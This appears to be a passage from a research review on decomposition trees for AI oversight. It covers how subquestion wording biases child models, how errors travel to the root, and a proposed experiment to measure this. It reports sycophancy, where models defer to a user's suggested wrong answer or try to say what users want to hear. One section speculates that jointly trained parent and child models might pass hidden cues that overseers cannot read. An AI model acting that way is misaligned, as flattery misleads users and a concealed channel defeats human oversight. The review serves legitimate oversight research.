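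*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in when challenged. SycEval had reported different results for challenges made in advance and challenges made during a conversation. The paper found that most of this difference came from whether the challenge named a target answer, not from its timing. If the same holds in a tree, a brief requesting a second opinion should leave out the parent's answer, even as a doubt or an objection.

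### Do fresh contexts keep bias out?

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the main experiment on bias in a decomposition tree. They compared three ways for a model to reason before answering. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous context that includes the original question. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context.

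The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, which covered linked facts, everyday reasoning, school science and common misconceptions. They also had the model answer directly, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

They then introduced two kinds of bias. In one test, the user said they thought a wrong option was correct but were curious about the model's view. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example was A, and the researchers looked only at questions whose correct answer was not A.

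| Method | Accuracy without bias | Change with a wrong suggestion, in points | Change with examples always A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | −34.1 | Not applicable |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | −16.6 | −7.1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −21.3 | −1.2 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −29.1 | −2.8 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | −9.2 | +2.1 |

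The always-A examples barely affected any method that reasoned first, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. The suggested answer had a much larger effect. Splitting the question gave no protection by itself, since chain-of-thought decomposition lost 29.1 points, more than any other method that used examples. The loss fell to 9.2 points when the model answered its subquestions in fresh contexts.

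This makes sense if the suggestion works by biasing the reasoning. A model whose prompt includes "I think the answer is B" may lean towards B in each subanswer. One of the study's sample questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. A child that receives only "When was the band Paramore formed?" has no information about which answer the user favours.

The methods also differed in their instructions, which may explain part of the improvement. In the last step of factored decomposition, the model was told that the subanswers had "been carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and that it should defer to them. This instruction may make a model resist the user's suggestion even if the fresh contexts have no effect. The study did not test the instruction and the fresh contexts separately.

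Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought on unbiased questions by 4.2 points. With a wrong suggestion in every question, it was more accurate, at 72.6% against 64.7%. If b is the share of questions that contain a wrong suggestion, the two methods are equally accurate when:

86.0 − 21.3b = 81.8 − 9.2b

The solution is b ≈ 0.35, so factored decomposition had higher average accuracy than chain of thought only if more than about 35% of questions carried a wrong suggestion. This threshold would be higher if some of the other questions carried correct suggestions, which presumably help chain of thought more. Even below the threshold, an overseer might prefer factored decomposition, because a consistent push towards the user's view is harder to detect than scattered errors.

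The results come from one model of the Claude 1.3 generation, and the bias test does not seem to have been replicated since. Questions in two of the four datasets had only two options, so a wrong suggestion was the only alternative to the correct answer and may have had an unusually strong effect. Others have since used the method for different purposes. In *Researchy Questions* (2024), for example, factored decomposition received the highest scores on questions that needed long answers, but those scores measured quality, not resistance to bias.

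### How slant could pass through the parent

The remaining loss of 9.2 points shows that some bias still affected the answers. The parent could mention the suggested option in the subquestions, or write neutrally worded subquestions that cover only facts favouring that option. Bias could also enter at the final step, where the model receives the original question again and may not use subanswers that conflict with the suggested option. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed.

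The worked examples in the prompts may have limited bias in which subquestions the model chose. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the model often asked about every answer option in turn, as the examples did. Without such examples, a parent model might look only for support for the option the user mentioned.

One of the paper's sample trees shows how an assumption can pass from the root question into the subquestions. The root question was "When should you watch out for vampires?", and the correct option was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The parent began each of its first three subquestions with "According to common folklore and mythology". The children answered that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night and that the moon affects them. The parent included these answers in a fourth subquestion, where it again asked when to watch out for vampires, and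 the child replied "During a new moon". The tree's final answer was "in dark places".

A child had answered plainly that vampires don't exist, but the parent kept the root question's assumption and instructed the next child to work within it. The wording was probably not the only cause, because in the paper's example of chain-of-thought decomposition, the model generated a subquestion asking directly whether vampires were real, answered no, and still chose a wrong option. A single sample can't show how often this happens.

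In the contract tree, the company might ask, "How can we stop Dana Reid from breaching her non-compete?" This assumes that the clause binds her. The parent might then give a child the subquestion "What can a company do when an employee breaches a valid non-compete clause?" The word "valid" assumes an answer to the question the tree was supposed to examine, even though the subquestion sounds neutral and a child could answer it perfectly.

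Leaving out context can make a tree look less biased than it is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran another test in which users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of answers with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with chain of thought and 5.2% with chain-of-thought decomposition.

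The researchers doubt that this was real resistance. The model was openly trying to work out what the user would want to hear, and it probably failed because its subquestions left out what the children needed to know about the user. A parent that wrote better briefs might have produced more flattery. Inherited slant could therefore get worse as parents get better at writing briefs, because they would pass on the user's opinions as accurately as the facts.

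### Does the writer suit the answerer?

The same subquestion can work well for one child model and badly for another, so some researchers have adapted the model that writes subquestions to the one that answers them. In *Text Modular Networks*, Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write subquestions in the style that an existing answering model handled best. Their system had two answerers, a calculator and a model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of factual questions whose answers are short phrases in a given paragraph.

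The researchers first trained a model to write SQuAD-style questions from a paragraph, an expected answer and a few words to use. This model wrote several candidate subquestions for each step of a complex question. The researchers gave the candidates to the answerer and kept only those that produced the expected answer. They then trained the parent on the remaining sequences of subquestions. At run time, the parent had to write each subquestion without seeing the answer.

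One complex question was how many years the services sector took to rebound. The system generated subquestions about what year the sector rebounded (2003) and when it "start[ed] to take a dip" (2002), then sent the two years to the calculator. The phrase about a dip does not appear in the original question, so earlier systems that built subquestions from pieces of the original could not have produced it.

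On a dataset of questions about numbers in text, the finished system scored 3.7 points below a leading specialised model, but it scored 7 points higher on a robustness test. The selection method has a weakness when used for oversight, because it keeps any wording that gets the expected answer from the answerer, whether or not a person would consider the question clear or fair. SQuAD-style questions rarely contain their own answers, which probably kept this system from selecting leading questions, but the same filter could favour them if it were applied to yes/no questions.

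*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023) measured how often subquestions written by one model helped or harmed a separate answerer. The answerer first answered a question about an image. The other model then wrote a subquestion, and the answerer answered it and tried the original question again with that exchange in its context. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter answerer on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge to answer.

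| Writer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| 250 million | 10.4% | 53.1% |
| 780 million | 9.2% | 30.8% |
| 3 billion | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 billion, the answerer itself | 7.8% | 10.9% |
| 11 billion | 9.9% | 24.4% |

Across eight datasets, subquestions written by larger models turned fewer right answers wrong, but model size explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). When the answering model used subquestions on all the questions, it lost more right answers than it gained, whichever model in the table wrote them. Even with its own subquestions, it corrected about 4% of all answers and turned about 5% from right to wrong, since it had started with roughly half of them right.

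The 3-billion-parameter answerer was misled least by its own subquestions on all four datasets in this part of the study. This may be because it could see the image when it wrote them, unlike the other writers, rather than because models write best for themselves. This pattern did not hold for the 11-billion-parameter answerer. On A-OKVQA, its own subquestions turned 26.4% of its right answers wrong, compared with 20.6% for subquestions from a 3-billion-parameter model that couldn't see the image.

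Many subquestions from the smallest writers were gibberish, but these sometimes helped the answerers correct more errors than sensible ones did. The strangest result came from asking the model whether a caption described an image. Subquestions from the 250-million-parameter writer raised the larger answerer's accuracy from 46.5% to 68.6%, while those from the 11-billion-parameter writers raised it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

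Another experiment in the study helps to explain this. Subquestions and answers written by people raised the smaller answerer's accuracy by 9.6 points. When the researchers scrambled their word order, the gain was still 5.9 points. They conclude that the models were responding to more than which words were present, because scrambling reduced the gain. But more than half of the gain remained, probably in part because the scrambled text still contained the words of the correct subanswers. The models are small and old by current standards, so today's models may pay more attention to what a subquestion means.

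### What if parent and child train together?

In the systems described so far, the answerer did not learn from the parent's questions. Developers could instead train both models together and reward them when the root answer is correct. The parent's wording could then become a cue to the answerer that human readers miss. The following argument about what such training might do is not a result.

The reward depends only on the root answer. If a phrase in a subquestion makes the child's reply more useful, training will make the parent more likely to write it and the child more likely to react to it. The reward does not require the phrase to mean the same thing to the child as it does to a person.

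Suppose the root answer depends on one yes/no subquestion about a clause. The parent's own guess is right 85% of the time, while a child working from the clause is right 70% of the time. Suppose too that the last step must follow the child's answer, similar to the instruction Radhakrishnan and colleagues used. With honest wording, the tree is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose the parent starts writing "Does the clause apply to…?" when it expects a yes and "Does the clause cover…?" when it expects a no. If the child learns the pattern, the tree is right 85% of the time, and training rewards both models for the change. The child would only be repeating the parent's guess, but a lawyer checking the tree would see a neutral question and what looks like an independent answer.

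In this example, the rule meant to make the tree depend on its subanswers creates the pressure to use a code. If the last step could use the parent's guess directly, the tree could reach 85% without one. Even then, a cue might be useful for other reasons. The parent could learn to use a particular phrase whenever English law governs the contract, and the child could learn to apply English law when it sees that phrase. The answers would improve, but a reader who saw only the subquestion would not know why the child had chosen English law.

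This might not happen quickly. Both models start out with ordinary language, in which "apply" and "cover" mean nearly the same thing, and a code helps only after both have begun to use it. If developers train only the parent, it can exploit only wording to which the child already responds. The easiest way to do that may be naming an answer in the subquestion, which a human reader can see. But the gibberish subquestions in the study by Khan and colleagues changed the answers of a model that had never trained with their writer, so some of the wording that works on an unchanged child may mean nothing to a person.

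A private code between a parent model and its children also requires that the children stay the same. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that many existing lead models learn to plan a task and choose workers for it at the same time. This ties them to one set of workers, so developers must retrain them when the set changes. That dependence concerns who gets each subtask rather than how the lead words it, but a parent that always trains with the same children could similarly come to depend on how they read its questions.

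## How far does a changed answer travel up the tree?

Whether a changed answer also changes the root answer depends on how parents combine their children's answers and whether those answers tend to change together. Suppose five children all answer yes, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing to no. The root answer changes 41% of the time if a yes requires all five children to answer yes, but less than 1% of the time if it follows the majority.

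These figures come from an idealised model. Several studies have followed real errors through trees of language models, mostly with models released before 2026. They counted errors of every kind and did not reword subquestions to see which of the changed answers reached the root.

### The arithmetic of an idealised tree

Suppose the parent in the contract tree will conclude that Harrow can enforce the clause only if five conditions hold: the clause covers redundancy, Harrow has a legitimate interest to protect, twelve months is no longer than necessary, 20 miles is no wider than necessary, and Harrow has not lost its rights by breaking the contract itself. Suppose also that all five hold, that the parent's wording flips each child's answer from yes to no with probability 0.1, and that the parent itself makes no mistakes. The 0.1 is a round number within the range of GPT-4.1's mismatch rates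 in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, which ran from 3% to 14%.

If a root needs a yes from all five of its children, and each independently returns yes with probability 0.9, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the root fails 41% of the time. With 25 leaves, the probability falls to 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07, and the root fails 93% of the time. Keeping the failure rate at 10% with 25 leaves would require a flip rate of about 0.4% per leaf.

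Now suppose the parent puts one question to five children and takes the most common answer. The root fails only if at least three of them flip:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

A single majority vote can't check five different conditions, but the parent could ask five children about each condition, take a majority vote on each, and require all five votes to come out yes. That tree also has 25 leaves, but it fails about 4% of the time instead of 93%.

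So far we have assumed that the answers flip independently. If one phrasing habit flips all five answers together 10% of the time, both rules fail 10% of the time. This can happen when one parent writes all the subquestions, because they may all contain the same guess or slant. In the next table, the five answers flip together or not at all in some trees, and flip independently in the rest.

| Share of trees where answers flip together | Failure rate, all five must say yes | Failure rate, majority of five |
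|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 38% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Each child's flip rate is 10% in every row, so the combining rule and the correlation between children matter as much as the flip rate. Even a small correlation doubles the failure rate of the majority vote. Correlation also hides the failure from the parent. When five children answer the same question, independent flips cause disagreement that the parent can investigate, but a shared habit makes all five answers match.

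Correlation lowers the failure rate when the root needs a yes from all five children, but only because all five conditions are true in this example. Suppose two are false, so the root should answer no, and the wording turns a false condition's no into a yes 10% of the time. The root then wrongly answers yes only if both answers flip. The chance of that is 1% if the flips are independent, but 10% if the parent words every subquestion as though the answer were yes and this flips both answers together.

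### What the model leaves out

In a real system, a parent node can detect errors in its children's answers. In *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built trees with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. Each parent produced one answer from its children's answers, one from retrieved documents and one from the model's memory, and the system kept the answer with the highest confidence score.

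One root question asked which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in the Modern Drummer Hall of Fame. The model needed to check that the band had such a drummer, but its second subquestion asked which drummer of Rush was in the Hall of Fame. A simpler system, which returned the answer to the last subquestion, gave "Neil Peart". The parent in the tree read the same two subanswers alongside the original question and answered "Rush". The badly written subquestion didn't make the parent's answer wrong because a drummer's name plainly couldn't answer a question about which band it was.

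A plausible wrong answer gives the parent no sign that it is wrong, and a parent that notices a contradiction must still choose which subanswer to accept. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) classifies contradictions as a separate cause of error. In these cases, the model that combined the subanswers had received one true statement and one that the decomposing model had invented.

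Answers more detailed than yes or no can also go wrong in more ways. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), the main source of error was a wrong answer to one subquestion that carried through to the end. Some first answers were incomplete lists that lacked the needed item, so later subquestions could not lead to the right answer. But the extra detail can also help the parent detect a mistake. The reply "No, because she resigned" reveals that the child has misread the facts about Dana Reid, which a bare "no" would hide.

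Unlike the idealised parent, real parents also make mistakes when they split questions and combine answers. In *PRoH* (2025), a system that splits questions and searches a store of linked facts, 43% of errors arose when the model wrote the final answer and 33% when it planned the subquestions. Finding answers to the subquestions caused the fewest errors.

Cao and colleagues checked 150 apparent errors by hand and found that 85 were due to the scoring or the dataset's own answers. Faulty decomposition caused 18 of the other 65. These counts don't separate bad wording from a bad choice of what to ask, but they show that a tree can fail even when every child answers its subquestion correctly.

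### Errors in deeper trees

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each step succeeded in trees with several levels. Llama 3 70B had to join the letters at a certain position in each word of a list. It could split the list, then split the parts again. Each worker saw only its own subproblem, and parent nodes merged the results.

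The table shows results for prompts that contained worked examples from other kinds of task. The model split the lists correctly at every size.

| Words in the list | Leaf answers correct | Merges correct | Root answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% | 11% |

At 90 words, most individual steps succeeded but nearly nine in ten root answers were wrong. One wrong letter anywhere spoils the final string, so this task resembles the rule that all children must say yes. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues give a formula that adds the parent's own mistakes:

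P(root correct) = P(split correct) × P(merge correct) × the product of P(child correct) over all children

If a child splits its subproblem again, the same formula gives that child's probability of being correct.

The published results allow a rough check of the formula. At 20 words, the system made ten model calls per problem, which fits a tree with three splits, four leaves and three merges. For that tree, the formula predicts that 0.92⁴ × 0.96³ ≈ 63% of root answers will be correct, compared with the 71% measured. At 90 words, judging by the number of calls, the tree had about nine leaves and eight merges, for which the formula predicts 7% and the measured figure was 11%.

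The roots did slightly better than predicted both times. Errors may have clustered in the same problems, or parent nodes may have corrected some of them. With only 100 problems at each size, chance could also explain the differences.

The instructions allowed parents to fix mistakes. In one example, a subproblem was missing its data, which also spoiled a second subproblem that depended on it, but the parent recovered the correct answer when it merged the results. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues observed that, in such cases, the model ignored the subanswers and tried to solve the whole problem itself. This repair works only if the parent can answer without its children, which it often can't on the hard questions that trees are meant for.

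Fewer steps leave fewer chances for error. At 70 words, 84% of root answers were correct with worked examples from the letter task itself, compared with 28% with the general examples. The more accurate setup had smaller trees, with about 9 calls per problem instead of 26. The two setups also differed in their problem descriptions and in the methods used at the leaves, so tree size may explain only part of the gain.

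The problem also occurred without decomposition, when the model reasoned step by step in a single long answer. With general examples, the accuracy of this method fell even faster than the tree's, so the tree began to outperform it, even with repeated sampling, somewhere between 10 and 20 words.

Scores decline similarly on questions about facts. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several linked facts, the trees built by Cao and colleagues had F1 scores of 50.1 on questions with two facts, 38.1 with three and 23.3 with four. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, here out of 100. These figures are weaker evidence that errors travel up the tree, because questions that link more facts may be harder for other reasons.

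### Does regrouping the questions change the answer?

Without knowing the correct answer, a researcher can compare a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches through a decomposition. If the two agree, the model is operadically consistent on that question. The name comes from operads, which mathematicians use to describe how operations with several inputs can be composed.

In their June 2026 paper, Bottman and Richardson define the idea more generally, requiring the same final answer from every way of merging neighbouring questions in the tree. A tree of n questions has n − 1 links, and each can be merged or left alone, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ groupings. Their example about the end of World War 2 has three questions and therefore four groupings. The questions might be worded as follows, with each blank filled by the previous answer.

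| Grouping | Questions the model answers | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing merged | When did World War 2 end? Who was President at ___? Who was ___'s wife? | Bess Truman |
| First two merged | Who was President when World War 2 ended? Who was ___'s wife? | Bess Truman |
| Last two merged | When did World War 2 end? Who was First Lady at ___? | Bess Truman |
| All merged | Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended? | Eleanor Roosevelt |

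By this definition, Llama 3 8B Instruct was inconsistent. Eleanor Roosevelt was First Lady for most of the war, but her husband died in April 1945, before it ended. The example also shows how a subanswer can lose information. If the first child's answer is only "1945", the next question has two correct answers, because both Roosevelt and Truman were President that year.

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested a simpler version on twelve models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, using four datasets of 403 to 625 questions each. For each question, a model gave a direct answer, then answered two subquestions, the second of which contained the answer to the first. People had written most of the decompositions, and the models had to answer in a few words without explaining.

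Models whose own answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.86 to 0.94 depending on the dataset. The researchers also measured how often a model's answers agreed when it reasoned through the same question ten times. This rate correlated with accuracy about as strongly on two datasets (0.93 and 0.87), but much less on the other two (0.43 and 0.46).

Some correlation is expected, because two correct answers have to agree while two wrong ones can differ in many ways. The correlation also depends on how answers are scored. On DROP, a set of questions about numbers in text, it fell from 0.86 to 0.37 under the dataset's usual scoring, which treats "five" and "5" as different answers. The lower figure was not statistically significant. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether answers matched, the correlations on the four datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

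On five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, agreement among three repeated answers predicted correctness better than operadic consistency did. Another model extracted the two subquestions from the reasoning model's own working. Agreement had a pseudo-R² of 0.174 and operadic consistency 0.128, where a higher value means the signal predicts correct answers better. Together they scored 0.226. Operadic consistency added significant information on three of the four datasets but not on DROP.

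### Why this is only indirect evidence about wording

Regrouping changes how much a model must work out in one step, as well as the wording. When asked directly about the First Lady, Llama had to find the date, the President and his wife in one step. Its mistake could have come from that extra work, from the phrase "First Lady" or from both. A model could be inconsistent under regrouping even if paraphrasing never changed its answers.

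In one example from Bottman and colleagues, the wording of a subquestion did lead the model away from the correct answer. The root question was "What mythology is the city where Eutychides was born in a part of?" Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked directly. In the decomposition, it first correctly identified the city as Sicyon. The second subquestion then asked "What is Sicyon a part of?", and the model answered "Corinthia", the region around the city. That answer fits the subquestion, which omitted the word "mythology".

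In another example, a mistake in the first answer changed the wording of the next question. Asked which show "Steven the Sword Fighter" is part of, the model replied "Sixteenth episode". The next subquestion therefore asked how many players could play in the game based on "Sixteenth episode", and the model answered "No multiplayer" instead of the correct answer, seven. In a tree that fills answers into later questions, a wording change that alters one answer can also introduce a wording problem into the next subquestion.

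A direct answer and an answer built from subanswers can agree and still be wrong. When asked which place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is, the model answered "Coastal mountains" both directly and through subquestions, but the dataset's answer was "the Coast Range". If a parent question's slant affects both the direct answer and the subanswers, the two could agree because of that slant.

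All of these tests used chains of two questions. Bottman and colleagues expect consistency to fall as chains get longer, but they leave longer chains and branching trees to later work. The contract tree is a branching tree, since its parent has to combine the answers of several children.

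## How would one measure wording effects in a working tree?

Researchers can measure wording effects by changing the wording of one subquestion, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the child's answer and the root answer change. They also need to rerun the tree with the original wording, because some answers change between runs even when the wording doesn't. If people and models each serve as both parent and child, the experiment can also show whether findings from trees run by people apply to trees run by models.

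The design below is a proposal, and no published experiment seems to have carried out all of it. The numbers in its worked examples are invented except where they come from a named study.

### The closest existing experiments

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, altered questions given to ten models that worked in several steps, then compared the models' steps and final answers with those for the original questions. Paraphrases and synonym swaps changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or irrelevant additions did. The first step usually stayed the same, but the reasoning began to diverge at the second step.

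That gap depended heavily on the model. It averaged 11 points in the 48 test setups without a Qwen model, which implies about 40 points in the other 20. Small Qwen models also wrote and vetted the paraphrases in the main tests, so the gap may have depended on which model wrote the paraphrases and which one answered them. The study reworded only the starting question, which would be the root in a tree.

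Other studies have varied the source of the subquestions. *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* compared subquestions from people with subquestions from GPT-3, and *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) gave the same T5 model subquestions from four sources. Only models answered in both studies, so neither can show whether people would have reacted differently to the same text.

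### Who writes, who answers and in which wording

The experiment could use 130 root questions about short contracts, each with four subquestions whose answers lawyers have agreed on in advance. A person and a model each write a version of every subquestion from the same notes, such as "scope of clause; redundancy; applies or not". Without shared notes, the two writers might ask about different things, and differences in the answers could then come from what was asked as well as how it was worded.

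Each version then needs a neutral rewrite and a leading one. For the leading rewrite, the original writer gets an expected answer and rewrites the subquestion as someone who believes that answer would ask it. The expected answer should be correct for half of the subquestions and wrong for the other half, since a parent's guess can be either.

People and models both answer subquestions in all three wordings, which makes 12 combinations of writer, answerer and wording. Each child sees the contract clause and one subquestion, and replies "yes", "no" or "can't tell" with a short reason. No person answers the same subquestion in more than one wording, and each model call starts in a fresh context.

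| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Original wording against the same wording again | Random variation |
| Original wording against the neutral rewrite | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Neutral rewrite against the leading rewrite | The pull of a suggested answer |
| People against models, answering the same text | Whether models react more than people |
| Person-written against model-written subquestions, same answerer | Whether the writer's style matters |
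| People in both roles against models in both roles | Whether findings from human-run trees carry over |

The leading rewrite needs a neutral rewrite as its control because any edit can change some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. With the same kind of control, they still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

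Yang and colleagues also matched the size of the edits in the leading and neutral rewrites. If a leading rewrite only adds "surely", a neutral rewrite that replaces half the sentence is a poor control, because it could change more answers simply by changing more words.

Suppose the leading rewrites move answers towards the suggested option by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| | Person answers | Model answers |
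|---|---|---|
| Person writes | 4 | 9 |
| Model writes | 5 | 16 |

A researcher who tested only people would measure a wording effect of 4 points, but the effect in a model-run tree is 16. Replacing the human answerer with a model adds 5 points and replacing the human writer adds 1, so the two changes would bring the effect to 10 if they simply added together. The other 6 points appear only when a model answers a model's question. Without testing the two mixed combinations, in which a person writes and a model answers or the reverse, a researcher would find the 12-point difference but could not explain it.

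Human results could still be useful if wording affects people and models on the same subquestions, even by different amounts. Tests on people would then show which subquestions are risky, though not how much a model's answers would change. Researchers can check whether the same subquestions are affected by comparing the effect on each one in human and model trees.

### How much of the change is random?

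If the answers to a child question disagree 6% of the time when the wording stays the same and 14% when it changes, the change in wording adds 8 percentage points of disagreement. The 6% should be an average over both wordings, because one may produce more variable answers than the other. Measuring it requires asking the question at least twice in each wording.

Those 8 points are the average squared change in the probability of a yes, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues' formula. The average would be about 0.08 if the probability changed by 28 points on every subquestion (0.28² ≈ 0.08), or if it reversed completely on 8% of subquestions and didn't change on the rest. Two answers per wording are too few to distinguish these cases for a particular subquestion, so some subquestions need many more repeats.

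Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, used 25. They asked five Llama and Gemma models for rough estimates, such as costs or travel times, using 12 versions of each task that differed in substance and 10 paraphrases of each version. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, suggest fewer runs for multi-step systems, with three wordings, 5 to 10 repeats and two models at each stage.

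Measuring wording effects requires repeated runs even at temperature zero. Camuffo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's probability of choosing one of two business plans still ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 across identical prompts at that setting.

People remember their earlier answers, so two different people should answer each wording. They may disagree by chance or because people differ. Both factors also contribute to disagreement across wordings, so subtracting the disagreement within a wording from the disagreement across wordings still isolates the effect of wording.

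The experiment also needs some subquestions with a real change in meaning, because a child that always answers "yes" would have a flip rate of zero and look robust. For example, adding "except after redundancy" to the clause should change the answer to the redundancy subquestion, and a child that gives the same answer has missed the change. The smallest models in Kunievsky and Evans's study show this problem, since phrasing had little effect on their answers but real changes in the task explained only about 20% of the variation, compared with around 50% for the larger models.

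### Does the rewrite ask the same question?

A rewrite meant to be neutral can make a reliable child look unreliable if it changes the meaning. If 5% of the rewrites changed the meaning and half of those changed the answer, they would add 2.5 points to the flip rate, nearly a third of an 8-point excess. People should therefore check that both wordings in every pair mean the same thing, as people did for a sample in the study by Faghih and colleagues. The checkers should see only the text the child receives, because knowing the root question could help them fill in something the rewrite left out.

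Some drift will remain. Kunievsky and Evans, who also used human checks, acknowledge that small changes in framing or assumptions may have remained in their prompts. They argue that these changes would affect all the models they compared, since every model received the same prompts. For the same reason, comparing the flip rates of human and model children is safer than relying on either rate alone. The human children also provide a second check, because a rewrite that changes most people's answers has probably changed the question.

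Model-written paraphrases can make a question easier even when they keep its meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 of them. One original question said that someone had "five pen pals and stopped writing to two", and the paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction for the answering model. The model that wrote the paraphrases had not seen the correct answers, so hiding the answers is not enough to prevent this. A rewrite of the redundancy subquestion could do the same by describing the clause as one "that covers every kind of departure".

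People should therefore write half of the neutral rewrites and a model the other half, and researchers should report the results separately for each. If only the model's rewrites improve accuracy, the model has probably simplified the questions. Researchers should also check that the rewrites differ from each other, because in the same audit, two attempts at paraphrasing a question produced identical text for 138 of 200 questions.

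### Flips that averages hide

The published results should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because the two cancel out in average accuracy. Ideally they should also include every answer, so that readers can see which subquestions got different answers.

For leading rewrites, a better measure than the flip rate is how often children give the suggested answer under the leading rewrite compared with the neutral one. The flip rate ignores direction, and a suggestion that matches the child's existing answer causes no flip, even if it makes that answer more likely. Answer probabilities are better still, where the model's provider reveals them. Yang and colleagues note that a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of a yes doesn't change the most likely answer, so a count of flips misses it.

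Graders should not know which wording produced an answer, and they should grade by meaning to avoid the scoring errors that Hua and colleagues found.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose neutral rewrites change 10% of answers and leading rewrites change 15%. With separate questions for each kind of rewrite, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

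The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The two groups together need about 1,360 questions.

Giving both rewrites of the same question to the answerers reduces that number, because each question then serves as its own control. Let b be the share of questions whose answer changes only under the leading rewrite, and c the share whose answer changes only under the neutral one. Then:

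n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ (b − c)²

If 6% of answers change under both rewrites, b is 9% and c is 4%, so the experiment needs about 400 questions in total. If changes under the two rewrites are unrelated, it needs about 680, which is still half of 1,360.

Subquestions from the same tree are not fully independent, so the number of subquestions has to rise again. With four subquestions per tree and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, it rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, from 400 to 520. Dividing 520 by four gives the 130 root questions.

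Averaging repeated answers also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest reliable difference between two models is about 11 points if their results are treated as unrelated, 8 if they are compared problem by problem, and 2 to 4 if repeated answers are also averaged. These figures are for two models, but the same statistics apply to two wordings.

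Human answers are the most expensive part of the study. With two writers, three wordings and two answers to each wording, 520 subquestions require 6,240 human answers, or 1,040 hours at ten minutes each. Using 200 subquestions would cut this to 400 hours, but the smallest difference detectable in the human answers would then be about 8 points at best.

### Replacing one question and rerunning the tree

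A change in a child's answer matters only if it affects the root, and the size of the change in the child is a poor guide to the effect on the root. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three commercial models in a chain judged whether a Taiwanese official should be recalled, each passing its view and reason to the next. Planted comments shifted the view of the model that was given them, but the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs when the later models were not given the comments.

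The root answer alone is not enough either. As *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) notes, comparing only final outputs would not show where a difference first entered. Researchers should therefore record the answer at every node and test one subquestion at a time:

1. Run the tree and save every subquestion and answer.
2. Choose one child at random and give a fresh copy of it the reworded subquestion.
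3. Replace the old answer with the new one, leaving the other children's saved answers alone.
4. Rerun the parent and every node above it, up to the root.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the original wording as a control.

The control matters because parents' answers also vary. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a control when testing whether models could repair failed runs by AI agents in a simulated shop's back office. They restored each run to a chosen step, replaced that step, and let the agent continue five times. They also replayed the original step five times and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's, so that a lucky second attempt did not count as a repair.

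Suppose the root answer changes in 3% of the control runs and 5% of the reworded runs, while the child's answers show the 8-point excess from before. Then 2 of the 8 points, about a quarter, have reached the root. Smaller differences take larger samples to detect. If the 5-point gap between neutral and leading rewrites shrank by 54% by the time it reached the root, detecting it there could take almost five times as many questions as at the child.

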